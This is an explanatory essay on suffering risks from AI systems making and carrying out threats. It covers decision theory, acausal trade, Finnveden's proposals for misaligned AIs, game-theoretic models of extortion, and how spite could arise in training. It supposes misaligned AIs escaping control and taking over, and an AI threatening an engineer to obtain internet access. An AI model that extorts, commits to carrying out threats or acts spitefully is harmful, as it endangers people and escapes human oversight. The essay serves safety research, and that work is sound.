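# Suffering risks from AI dispositions to make and carry out threats

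## S-risks, threats and acausal trade

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, a 2016 Center on Long-Term Risk paper by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an event that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Writers on s-risks focus mostly on the far future, space settlement and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because these could increase both the number of beings able to suffer and the power of whoever controls their lives. Some of them study threats. An AI bargaining with another powerful agent might threaten to cause terrible suffering unless it gets its way, and might then carry out the threat. Other researchers, sometimes the same people, propose shaping AI systems to cooperate even with agents they can never meet. A practical question for both lines of work is whether an AI that is good at this kind of cooperation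 would also be more willing to make threats or carry them out.

In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) defines "cosmically significant" suffering as several orders of magnitude more than exists today. Factory farming does not meet that threshold, although people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. An s-risk also need not make the future bad overall. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. That counts as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, the usual name for an event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

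Baumann classifies s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product, as when an economy or a research programme runs on minds that suffer and those who profit do not care enough to stop it. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer on a great many planets. In an agential s-risk, an agent causes the suffering deliberately. Baumann's examples include sadism, tribal hatred and vengeance, as well as a party to an escalating war that threatens to bring about the worst outcomes it can to make the other side yield. Neither side has to enjoy the suffering. DiGiovanni makes the same point about AIs in conflict. If they fail to reach a compromise, they may create harm as a tactic, even though none of them wants harm for its own sake and all would afterwards prefer to have avoided it.

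An executed threat can be worse than human extinction, while the outcome of an AI being merely indifferent to people need not be. Most goals an AI could have involve neither causing nor preventing suffering. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone while acquiring metal and energy, but the paperclips it left behind would feel nothing. It might also run computations that suffer, if these helped its planning, which would be an incidental s-risk. A threatener, by contrast, chooses whatever harm the target most wants to prevent. If the target cares about the welfare of sentient beings, that harm may well be suffering, in the largest quantity and the worst form the threatener can produce.

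Researchers disagree about how much weight such scenarios deserve. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, hold that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. DiGiovanni thinks the worst of them are much less likely than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks from AI, believes that several agential s-risks are among the largest in expectation, whereas Baumann warns that all the scenarios he can describe may make up only a small fraction of the total. These are judgements about unprecedented events, and no data settle them. The weight people give these scenarios also depends on their ethics. Someone who prioritises preventing intense suffering over every other aim will care about even a very small probability of it, while a classical utilitarian may put more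 effort into securing a flourishing future.

### Threats, and three ways of being disposed towards them

A threat is a declared or predictable policy of harming a target unless it meets a demand, where doing the harm would leave the threatener worse off. This last condition distinguishes a threat from a warning. An army that announces it will take a province is giving a warning, because it wants the province and has a reason to march however the inhabitants reply. A racketeer who promises to burn down a shop unless the owner pays is making a threat, because once the owner has refused, setting the fire would bring in no money and risk prison. The threatener does not have to state the policy, because it already affects the target's choice if the target can work out what would follow a refusal.

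Extortion and deterrence both fit the definition of a threat. They differ in how the target fares compared with a baseline in which the two parties leave each other alone. Extortion makes the target worse off than this baseline whether or not it complies, since an extorted shopkeeper loses either money or the shop. Deterrence makes a compliant target no worse off. For example, a state that promises to bomb any invader does nothing to a neighbour that doesn't invade. The parties to a real dispute often disagree about the baseline, and two states that claim the same island will each call their own threats deterrence and the other's extortion. Calling a threat deterrence also does not reduce the suffering of the people bombed if it fails.

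How much harm threats do depends on three dispositions, a disposition being a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones an agent never met in training. Agents can be more or less disposed to make threats, to yield to them, and to execute them, that is, to carry out the harm after the target has refused. An execution needs a threat, a refusal and a threatener that follows through:

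P(execution) = P(threat) × P(refusal, given a threat) × P(follow-through, given a refusal)

A single change in an agent's character can push these factors in opposite directions. Suppose that becoming firmer cuts an agent's chance of being threatened from 20% to 5% but raises its chance of refusing when threatened from 10% to 100%. If threateners always follow through, the share of encounters in which a threat is carried out rises from 2% to 5%. With other numbers, firmness would lower that share. A threatener's reputation for always following through may frighten more targets into yielding, which would make extortion succeed more often but might mean fewer threats are carried out. The worst pairing is an agent committed to carrying out its threats facing one committed to never giving in. The Center on Long-Term Risk draws attention to this pairing and compares such incompatible commitments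 to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and crash if neither swerves.

### Choosing against an exact copy

An agent's behavior in such encounters depends partly on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose actions based on its beliefs and goals. Philosophers often use a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies to compare these rules. Two copies of a computer program run in separate rooms, with identical inputs and no way to communicate. Each can either give the other 100 points or keep 10 points for itself. Each program's only goal is to maximize its own score.

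Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Neither program's choice affects the other's, so a program that follows CDT treats the probability *p* that its copy gives as fixed. Keeping is worth 100*p* + 10 points and giving 100*p*. Keeping is better by 10 points whatever *p* is, so both programs keep and each ends up with 10.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) says that an agent should choose the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. Identical programs with identical inputs do the same thing, so a program that gives can infer that its copy gives too, and that it will receive 100 points. If it keeps, it can infer that it will end up with only 10. A program that follows EDT therefore gives. The programs need not be identical. If the other program gives with probability *q* when this one gives, and with probability *r* when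 this one keeps, EDT favours giving as long as *q* − *r* is greater than 0.1. Defenders of CDT reply that giving does not cause the other program to give, so a program that gives simply loses 10 points. Their opponents respond that two copies following EDT get 100 points each, while two copies following CDT get 10 each.

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its particular situation. Suppose the two programs move in turn, a coin toss decides which goes first, and the second mover sees what the first one did. A second mover that has just received 100 points can raise its score to 110 by keeping. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping, because the second mover already knows the other's choice. A first mover that foresees this will keep as well, and each program ends with 10. An updateless program evaluates whole policies as though the coin had not yet been tossed.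 If both programs follow the policy "give if first, and return a gift if second", each earns 100 points, and no other shared policy earns more on average. So the updateless program returns the gift, even though keeping would earn it 10 more points. This willingness to accept a loss now for the sake of a policy that looked good earlier makes it a trustworthy partner, but a threatener needs the same willingness to carry out its threat after the target has refused.

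### Acausal trade and ECL

In acausal trade, agents that cannot affect each other benefit each other because each acts on a prediction of the other or on the similarity of their decisions. *Acausal Trade*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates it with one agent whose goals require time and another whose goals require space. If the first is in a universe with plenty of space and little time, it can do little for its own goals but a great deal for the other's, and the second may be in the reverse position. Averaged over the universes in which it might find itself, each does better if both have a policy of serving whichever goals are easier to serve locally. No contract or reputation enforces the trade. Each agent has to infer that the other probably exists, work out what it wants, and predict whether it would reciprocate, perhaps by simulating it or by noticing that they think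 alike. Cheating at the last moment does not help against a good predictor, which would have foreseen it and withheld its own side of the deal. The trade fails if either party predicts badly, or if the weaker one has nothing the stronger one wants.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means promoting the values of distant agents who make decisions similarly, because doing so is evidence that they do the same. It doesn't require a detailed model of any one partner. Oesterheld (2017) introduced the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, building on what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, which means cooperating with a sufficiently similar player because this makes the other's cooperation more likely. If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents that reason about cooperation in much the same way, and Oesterheld argues that they should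 all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. In a simple model, an agent that helps others loses *c*, measured in whatever it values, and gains *b* from each helper with different values. Its decision to help raises the probability of helping by *d* for each of *N* agents with different values, and by *e* for each of *M* agents that share its values and would lose the same amount by helping. Under EDT, helping is worthwhile if *Ndb* is greater than *c*(1 + *Me*). When *N* and *M* are huge, even tiny correlations suffice, and whether helping is worthwhile depends on the balance between the two groups. Nobody knows how to measure these correlations, and an agent that follows CDT ignores them. The Center on Long-Term Risk and its predecessor carried out some of the work on ECL, but the Center's *Overview* of work on the subject states that it is not currently one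 of the Center's research priorities.

### Finnveden's proposal

Lukas Finnveden applied these ideas to AI design in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (January 2024, updated May 2025). He considers the case where people fail to align AI, meaning to give it the goals they intend, and also fail to keep it out of power. Some misaligned AIs would still be preferable to others, so he asks which properties people should hope for and whether they could influence those properties with methods too weak to make the AI safe. He regards every such scheme as much worse than successful alignment.

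One group of his suggestions concerns dispositions that would give a misaligned AI better interactions with other powerful agents. "Better" means that the others end up better off by their own lights, especially where the AI itself does not lose much. He names three kinds of beneficiary:

- Humans, if there is a period in which misaligned AIs have escaped control and could plausibly take over, but humanity still has a fighting chance. A settlement might then leave both sides better off than a war.
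- Aliens, whether in this universe or so far away that only acausal interaction is possible. Some fraction of them may have values that overlap with human ones, and ECL may supply a further reason to care about the rest.
- Other misaligned AIs on Earth, if several groups of them gain power at about the same time. Finnveden finds the case for caring about their values weaker, though he does not dismiss it.

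Humans could also gain indirectly. The solar system is a negligible share of the resources within an AI's reach, so an AI could leave people a small utopia and give up almost nothing. Finnveden thinks it is reasonably likely that trade with distant civilisations would induce an AI to do this.

He lists four candidate dispositions. The first is a preference for EDT over CDT. An AI that follows EDT might find it rational to cooperate because of ECL, whereas one that follows CDT would see no reason to do favours for agents that cannot affect it.

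Removing spite from an AI means changing its preferences, which is separate from changing its decision theory. A spiteful agent wants to frustrate the preferences of others for its own sake, and will sacrifice other things it values to do harm even when it has demanded nothing. Human sadism shows that such preferences can arise without anyone designing them. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk list evolutionary pressures that may have favoured them, such as the use of harm to punish or to signal a willingness to accept losses to win a dispute. They suspect that some ways of training AIs together could exert similar pressures. Finnveden makes an exception for a mild desire for retribution, which might be acceptable or even good if it discourages bad behaviour without escalating a conflict.

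Diminishing marginal returns to resources make an agent less willing to gamble. Suppose an AI can either accept a settlement that guarantees it half of all resources or start a fight that wins everything or nothing at even odds. If its utility is the square root of its share, the settlement is worth 0.71 and the fight 0.5. If its utility is linear, the two are worth the same. If its utility is the square of its share, the settlement is worth only 0.25 and the fight is still worth 0.5, so the AI prefers to fight. Finnveden adds that strongly diminishing returns could greatly weaken an AI's motive to overthrow humans if people have shown they will treat digital minds well.

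*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) introduced the idea of "porous" values. An agent with a porous value cares about what happens across a vast region, but doing what it can locally to satisfy that value leaves nearly all its resources free for other uses. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants at least one "cookie", which might be a particular one-megabyte file, in every Hubble volume, a region roughly the size of the observable universe. The AI cannot place files in regions it will never reach, but a superintelligence there could do so with very few resources, in exchange for some influence over what the AI does at home. If a few of these superintelligences are friendly to humans, they could use their influence to improve human welfare.

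Bostrom also shows how to add a porous value to an AI's main goal. When the main goal's utility U₁ is positive, total utility is roughly U₁(1 + γU₂), where U₂ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures, for instance, the fraction of alien AIs that have made a cookie. If γ = 0.1, raising that fraction from zero to 1% adds 0.1% of U₁ to total utility. A paperclip-maker with 10¹¹ galaxies would therefore give up as many as 10⁸ of them to achieve this. (Bostrom writes 10⁹, but his formula gives 10⁸ when γ = 0.1.) At this scale, even a little leverage could gain humans a lot.

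To learn whether anyone could instil these dispositions, Finnveden suggests studying how training data, prompts and training methods shape the "personalities" of language models, and looking for properties that are easy to influence. Corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, may be hard to produce, while spite or an AI's decision theory may be easier to change. He doubts that the effects of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) will reliably carry over to the strange situations that matter, because nobody can give an AI a realistic simulation of humanity losing control.

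Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, observes that a measure against one great risk may increase another. Acausal cooperation is a plausible example, because the abilities that support trade also support threats. An agent that can predict which distant partners would return a favour can also predict which of them would make concessions to avoid harm. Similarly, a mechanism that binds an agent to keep a promise can bind it to carry out a punishment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* illustrates commitment with a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car.

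Conditional policies, under which an agent's conduct depends on what it knows about the other agent's, are not inherently safer. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes an agent, Alice, who demands the whole of a disputed resource if she can prove that her opponent, Bob, would eventually give in. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and she fights if they disagree. This policy lets her exploit an opponent who would yield, even though she would share with a firm one. DiGiovanni also counts a resolution to follow an updateless decision theory as itself a commitment, so training an AI to reason that way may already be a move in a bargaining game.

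Finnveden calls brinkmanship and threats very closely related to cooperative AI. He also points to commitment races, in which each party gains by committing first and may therefore commit too early, to terms the other has already ruled out. Bostrom says porous values help only if acausal trade tends towards a generally cooperative equilibrium. If an AI cares about events in distant regions, agents there can offer it things it values in trade, but under a less cooperative equilibrium they might threaten to destroy those things.

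## When a threat pays and why it is carried out

An agent gains by making a threat if the target is likely enough to yield, given what the agent could win and what it would lose by carrying the threat out. Baumann gives an example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each and value every dollar equally. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that wipes out everything Bob has. She demands $1,000 and says she will press the button if he refuses.

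| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat, or drops it | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Suppose that Alice always presses the button if Bob refuses. If Bob pays with probability *y*, her expected gain from making the threat is 1,000*y* − 500(1 − *y*) dollars, which is positive when *y* is above 1/3. Bob loses $1,000 if he pays, and $10,000 if he refuses and Alice presses, so he does better to pay if he thinks she is more than 10% likely to press.

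Changing the demand moves the two thresholds in opposite directions:

| Demand | The threat pays if Bob yields with probability above | Bob does better to yield if the chance of execution is above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 98% | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 33% | 10% |
| $9,000 | 5% | 90% |

If Alice demanded only $10, Bob would pay at the slightest risk, but she would hardly risk losing $500 for so little. She can also vary the harm she threatens. A larger harm makes Bob more willing to pay but usually costs more to carry out, so Baumann doubts that threateners would always choose the largest one available.

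Baumann expects extortion to work well only under three conditions. First, the threatener must be able to gain more than it could lose, and Alice could gain twice what she could lose. Second, the target must lose less by giving in than the further loss it risks by refusing, which for Bob is $1,000 against $9,000. Third, the threat must hurt the target more than the threatener, as Alice's does by a factor of 20. If any of these conditions fails, extortion becomes unattractive. During the Cold War, for example, neither superpower could sensibly demand money by threatening a nuclear attack, because the other could have struck back and done far more damage than the money was worth. The third condition is hard to apply when the stakes are not money, because two agents' utilities have no common unit.

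### Following through after a refusal

Once Bob has refused, Alice ends up with $9,500 if she presses the button and $10,000 if she does nothing. If she cares only about money and nobody else is watching, she will do nothing. Bob can predict this and refuse, and Alice can predict his refusal, so she has no reason to threaten him. Every threat has this difficulty, because the threatener by definition loses something by carrying it out.

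In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann imagines an AI that demands internet access from an engineer on the project and threatens to kill him if it takes over the world without his help. The AI would gain nothing by killing him after a takeover, so it is unclear how it could make the threat believable, though it might argue that a later version of the same system would carry it out. Baumann still suspects that a superintelligence could make most unprepared people give in.

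*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, lists four ways to make a threat plausible despite the cost of carrying it out. First, the threatener can bind itself irrevocably. Alice might build a machine that presses the button at noon unless the money has arrived. Second, the threatener can put up a forfeit. If Alice deposits $600 with someone who will keep it if she backs down, pressing the button becomes $100 cheaper than not pressing it. Third, the threatener can make the victim unsure what would be rational for it to do. Fourth, it can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. Since Bob pays once he thinks the chance that Alice will press the button is above 10%, a little doubt about her costs or her sanity may be enough.

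An audience can also give Alice a reason to follow through. Suppose she plans to threaten ten more people, and pressing Bob's button would make each of them 5 percentage points more likely to pay $1,000. That adds $500 to her expected income, which is exactly what pressing the button costs her. With a larger audience, she would profit from carrying out the threat. Baumann thinks the effects on reputation would usually be bad for the threatener, because others become less willing to trade with a known extortionist. But he considers this far from clear, and notes that a mafia may gain authority by carrying out its threats.

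### What makes extortion more or less likely

Retaliation raises the cost of carrying out a threat. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and that he is certain to use it if she uses hers. Carrying out her threat now costs Alice $2,500, so making it pays only if Bob yields with probability above 71%. But if she threatens him anyway, he refuses, and she carries out the threat, they destroy $13,500 in total, compared with $10,500 if he had no button. A counterthreat can therefore make threats less common but more destructive when they fail. Bob also has a credibility problem, because he would be spending $1,000 on revenge after the money Alice threatened was already gone. Baumann suspects that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion.

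The target's decision also depends on third parties, because giving in may encourage others to make demands, which can do the target far more harm than losing the sum demanded. Baumann considers terrorists who have captured an American journalist and want $1 million. The US government may value a citizen's life at much more than that, but paying would strengthen the group and invite further kidnappings. The major Western powers promised through the G8 not to pay ransoms, and by Baumann's account only the United States and Britain have kept the promise. Threats would be pointless in a population where nearly everyone refused and punished extortionists. Most agents have some interest in creating such a population, since extortion destroys value and few can be sure that they will always be the ones making the threats. But each would prefer to leave the refusing and punishing to others, and those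 who expect only to make threats have no such interest.

The effect of more targets depends on whether they coordinate. If Alice's button destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, she might extort them separately with little fear of reprisal, as ransomware gangs do. If the ten retaliated together, she would have less to gain from each and just as much to lose. Threatening all ten at once would give each a reason to refuse and hope that the others paid. Several threateners might also outbid one another with ever larger threats against the same victim, who could not satisfy them all. Baumann tentatively thinks such auctions would work badly for the threateners, because a victim facing many demands has more reason to refuse every one.

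A potential victim can also prepare for threats. Bob could put his wealth into things an extortionist cannot take, such as knowledge, or hide what he values most so that nobody knows what to threaten. He could also ally with other likely victims. But if he stockpiles the means to retaliate, outsiders may be unable to tell whether he plans to make threats himself.

Better prediction does not clearly favour the threatener or the target. Suppose Alice, who might threaten Bob, and Bob can read each other's source code. Alice might see that Bob would never pay and leave him alone, or Bob might pay because he sees that Alice has committed to carrying out her threat. Baumann finds no obvious solution even in this case. If only Alice can predict, Bob may be better off than she is, because he can commit to refusing and she will know it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs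 games between an attacker and a defender in which the defender's expected utility is lower when an informed AI is present. The AI would do better to keep quiet, but once it has learned the facts it has an incentive to disclose them, so the attacker cannot rely on its silence.

### Why rational agents end up in conflict

Carrying out a threat leaves both parties worse off than if they had agreed on the same division of resources without it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, raised the same puzzle about states. Both sides know before a war that fighting will be costly, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to the gamble of war. A state's expectation that it would gain by fighting does not explain why it failed to find that settlement. Fearon's two main explanations are private information that leaders have incentives to misrepresent, and commitment problems,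 in which both sides would prefer a bargain to war but cannot reach one because one side would later have reason to break it. He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, because states can usually compensate the loser or take turns.

Private information can lead to threats being carried out even when nobody makes an error. Suppose that 60% of the people in Bob's position would pay and 40% would never pay, and that Alice cannot tell which kind Bob is. She can set up her machine before making the demand. Her expected gain is 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $500, or $400, so she makes the threat, and in 40% of cases the machine carries it out. If she could tell who would refuse, she would threaten only the others, who would still pay, and no threats would be carried out. Those who would refuse would like to prove it, but those who would pay have every reason to make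 the same claim.

The target may also be uncertain about whether the threatener will follow through. If Bob knows that only 5% of people who make such threats carry them out, refusing costs him $500 on average and paying costs $1,000. He is right to refuse, but threateners will still carry out the threat after one refusal in twenty. If he believes the figure is 5% and it is actually 50%, refusing costs him $5,000 on average.

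*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level or greater abilities. Clifton's part of the sequence on the causes of conflict, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, adds miscoordination to Fearon's explanations. Fearon assumed that parties will settle on an efficient outcome if one is available, whereas Clifton assumes only that each maximises its expected utility given its beliefs. Two agents can then commit to incompatible demands because each thinks the other is likely enough to accept, and a race to commit first makes this more likely.

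Very capable AIs might remove some of these causes. An AI could let a rival inspect a copy of it, or two AIs could jointly build a successor designed to honour their treaty. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, their copies could inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. Sometimes it is enough that agents can prove their strength. The strongest do so to make others back down, the next strongest then do so to avoid being taken for weak, and so on.

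Clifton gives three reasons why AIs might still fight. An AI in a close race may not have time to make itself transparent. AIs may also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves. And a vast AI civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that a rival could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of resources. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects that AI could help to settle disputes by searching for compromises, monitoring agreements or mediating. But it also warns that people in a dispute may adopt AI to gain an advantage, and that conflicts could then start faster and on a larger scale. The paper compares AIs to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

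Clifton warns that modest improvements in commitment may increase total losses, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate them, because agents whose threats are more credible may commit to carrying them out more often. He reports that some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal game-theoretic modelling supports this. The modelling shows that the effect is possible, but it is little evidence of how large the effect would be among real AIs.

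All of these explanations assume that conflict is costly to the parties. Clifton defines a conflict as costly if there is another outcome that all of them would prefer. The suffering of bystanders does not count unless one of the parties cares about it, so conflict that harms humans may not be costly to the AIs. This could happen if an AI wanted to minimise another's utility, or if it would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything short of its preferred settlement. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely. Milder versions are more plausible, and they reduce the range of settlements an agent prefers to fighting.

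### Spite, vengefulness and risk-seeking

The Center on Long-Term Risk has tried to define these preferences in a way that researchers could test. *Measurement Research Agenda* (Taylor, 2024) defines an AI system as having a preference for some consequence if it chooses actions that it believes make the consequence more likely, across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. Spite is a preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, and vengefulness is spite directed at agents that the system believes have wronged or harmed it. A risk-seeking system prefers policies that increase the variance in the resources it ends up with.

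A little spite makes a large difference in the button example. Suppose Alice values every dollar Bob loses at 4 cents. Destroying his $10,000 is then worth $400 to her, so pressing the button costs her a net $100, and her threat pays if the probability that Bob yields is above about 9%, compared with 33% without spite. At more than 5 cents on the dollar, she would press it after a refusal without any machine or forfeit. But she would also press it if she had never made a demand, so her demand is no longer strictly a threat. Above about 5.6 cents, she would press it even after he had paid, so Bob would have no reason to pay unless she could bind herself to leave him alone. Strong spite of this general kind makes harm very likely and extortion harder.

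Alice is better placed to extort Bob if she is vengeful. Suppose she values each dollar Bob loses at 10 cents, but only if he has wronged her, and she regards a refusal as a wrong. If he refuses, pressing the button gives her satisfaction worth $1,000 and costs her $500, so she gains $500. If he pays, pressing it would still cost her $500 but bring her no satisfaction. Bob can see that she will ruin him only if he refuses, so he pays. If he misjudges her, or has a policy of never paying, she carries out the threat even if she never committed to it beforehand.

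Risk-seeking matters most when the stakes are a large share of what an agent owns. Suppose a larger threat would either win Alice $9,000 or cost her $9,000. If she values every dollar equally, the threat is worth making only if Bob is more than 50% likely to yield. The threshold falls to 27.5% if she is risk-seeking, with utility equal to the square of her wealth, and rises to 64% if she is risk-averse, with utility equal to its square root. In the original example, a risk-averse Bob with square-root utility does better to pay once the chance of execution is above 5%, while a risk-seeking Bob with squared utility holds out until it reaches 19%. Making every AI more risk-averse would therefore discourage threats but also make targets more willing to give in.

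There may be other reasons to want risk-averse AIs. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that if misaligned AIs were sufficiently risk-averse, humans could pay them on the order of ten cents a day to cooperate. Humans could credibly promise such small amounts, and the payments would do little to help an AI take over.

### How training might produce spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Nicolas Macé and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk describe four ways training could produce a spiteful AI.

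- Spite may work as a commitment device. If other agents can see that an AI is willing to suffer losses to harm them, they give in more often, and training rewards the AI for the result. Games like chicken create this pressure. In the evolutionary models from which the idea comes, it disappears if other agents cannot observe the preference.
- Harming others may raise an AI's score directly. If developers keep whichever agent finishes ahead, an action that costs an agent 1 point and its rival 3 points improves its position by 2.
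- An AI may copy spite from people, for example from demonstrations by someone who often retaliates to no advantage, or may wrongly infer it from human behaviour.
- A tendency that was useful in training may generalise badly. An AI might learn to punish cheats in one kind of game and go on to punish far too harshly elsewhere.

Punishment is particularly likely to generalise badly because developers may have few chances to correct it during training. Suppose a group of AIs learns to cooperate because each would punish any defection forever. If none of them defects, none carries out the punishment, so training never penalises it for being excessive. Human revenge also seems to extend beyond the cases where it is useful as a deterrent. According to a review that Macé and colleagues cite, people deciding how severely to punish focus more on how serious the offence was than on preventing another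 one, and players in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will not meet again.

Some remedies look easy to implement, such as scoring agents on their absolute performance, using fewer zero-sum games, or filtering vindictive behaviour out of the training data. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses the corresponding problem in tournaments. It generally advises breaking the link between a participant's decisions and the side effect that rewards spite, though doing so usually has some drawbacks.

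Macé and colleagues are not confident that these measures would work on an AI whose training had otherwise failed, but they think the attempt is moderately more likely to help than to harm. Their main concern is that rivals might offer worse terms to an AI they believed to be less spiteful, particularly one that shared human values. The researchers expect this effect to be small because rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is, or may have already settled their own policies.

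It is also hard to remove spite from an AI without removing useful deterrence. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Jim Buhler suggests that some spite may be desirable if it keeps other agents from bullying the AI. He distinguishes spite from sadism, which is a preference for suffering itself. A spiteful agent might be content to destroy a rival's paperclips, which hurts nobody, whereas a sadistic agent needs a victim that can feel. Developers might therefore try to remove sadism first. Buhler cautions that even this could increase s-risks, for instance if it left more agents in control of the far future and so created more opportunities for conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives more weight than the Center's earlier agenda to AIs that would create suffering outside any conflict. The Center's researchers now study how malicious traits emerge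 in language models.

Taylor uses "punitiveness" for a tendency to inflict disproportionately large punishments, and says researchers must distinguish it from deterrence and norm enforcement. An AI's behaviour alone may not be enough to tell them apart. One test is to let the AI punish someone when nobody will ever find out and the two will never meet again. A vengeful AI should still punish, while one that cares only about the deterrent effect of each punishment should hold back. But an updateless AI might punish too, because a policy of always punishing looked best before the offence. Punishment far harsher than deterrence could plausibly require would be better evidence of vengefulness, but researchers would have to judge how much punishment deterrence needs. Taylor also lists as an open question whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive.

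### Expected harm per encounter

Multiplying the probability of an execution by the harm it would do gives the expected harm of an encounter:

expected harm = T × (1 − Y) × E × H

T is the chance of a threat, Y the chance that the target yields, E the chance of execution after a refusal, and H the harm done. With T = 0.2, Y = 0.5 and E = 0.5, the expected harm is 0.05H. These values are a convenient baseline for comparisons, but nobody has measured them for advanced AIs.

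| Change from the baseline | T | Y | E | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05H |
| Threateners are less vengeful | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.03H |
| Threateners are less vengeful, and targets notice | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.042H |
| Threateners always follow through | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1H |
| Threateners always follow through, and targets yield more | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.02H |
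| Threateners always follow through, targets yield more, and extortion spreads | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.06H |
| Targets never yield, and threats are as common as before | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1H |
| Targets never yield, and threats become rarer | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.025H |

Threateners that always follow through may therefore do more harm or less, depending on how many targets yield and how many other agents start using extortion. With E unchanged, targets that never yield reduce the expected harm only if this cuts the number of threats by more than half.

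The formula includes only the harm from threats that are carried out. It leaves out what targets lose by giving in and what threateners do with their gains, which may be serious if they demand power. It also leaves out harm by agents that want no concession. H may also change with the other factors. Baumann notes that if threats become harder to make, extortion becomes less attractive, but those who still attempt it may make larger threats. Halving the number of threats does not reduce the expected harm if the remaining ones are twice as severe.

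## How reasoning about similar agents affects the choice to threaten

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) may have a reason not to make threats even when nobody can retaliate and nobody is watching. If agents elsewhere reason as it does, its decision to make threats is evidence that they will too, and some of them may be able to harm things it values. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) ignores this evidence.

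### Superrationality

The argument builds on Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, which Oesterheld explains with a game adapted from a 1983 article by Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. A player who answers C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and a player who answers D gets $5. Each player cares only about their own money. D pays a player $5 more whatever the others do, so a player following standard game theory answers D. But the players get only $5 each if they all answer D, compared with $38 each if they all answer C.

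The letter adds that Hofstadter chose the players because they think alike about strange problems like this one. A player who answers C can therefore expect more of the others to answer C. Suppose answering C raises by *d* the probability that each of the others did the same. The player then expects 38*d* dollars more in gifts and gives up $5, so C is better if *d* is above about 0.13. Gloor (2017), in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, argues that two deterministic reasoners running the same decision algorithm in very similar situations will almost never reach opposite conclusions. For example, in a game of chicken between exact copies, each driver can infer that going straight means a crash, so both swerve.

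Oesterheld illustrates cooperation across a large universe with an exchange of favours between an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and a distant one that values art. But his conclusion is broader and covers extortion, since he says superrational agents should also give up opportunities to exploit agents with other values.

### A threat as bad news

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI can threaten a stranger and expects to gain 2 by doing so, after allowing for the chance that the stranger refuses and the AI incurs a loss by carrying out the threat. Elsewhere, a second AI that reasons similarly can threaten something the first AI values. If it does, the first AI loses 10 on average, either by giving in or because the harm occurs. Let *q* be the probability that the second AI makes its threat if the first does, and *r* the probability that it does so if the first holds back.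 The first AI's expected value is 2 − 10*q* if it threatens and −10*r* if it holds back. Holding back is therefore better if *q* − *r*, a measure of the correlation between the two decisions, is above 0.2.

| *q* | *r* | Value of threatening | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −5 | −7 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | −5 | −6 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −5 | −3 |

An AI that follows CDT always reasons as in the top row, where threatening is better by 2.

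The threshold is the threatener's gain divided by the target's loss. It is usually well below 1, because targets of extortion tend to lose more than threateners gain. In the version of Alice's button where 60% of people in Bob's position pay and her machine ruins the other 40%, she gains $400 on average and her targets lose $4,600. If someone like her might do the same to her, she should hold back once the correlation exceeds about 0.09. If a threatener gains 2 and the target loses 1,000, the threshold is only 0.002. The argument for restraint is therefore strongest against the most destructive threats, provided the threatener also has something others could damage that badly.

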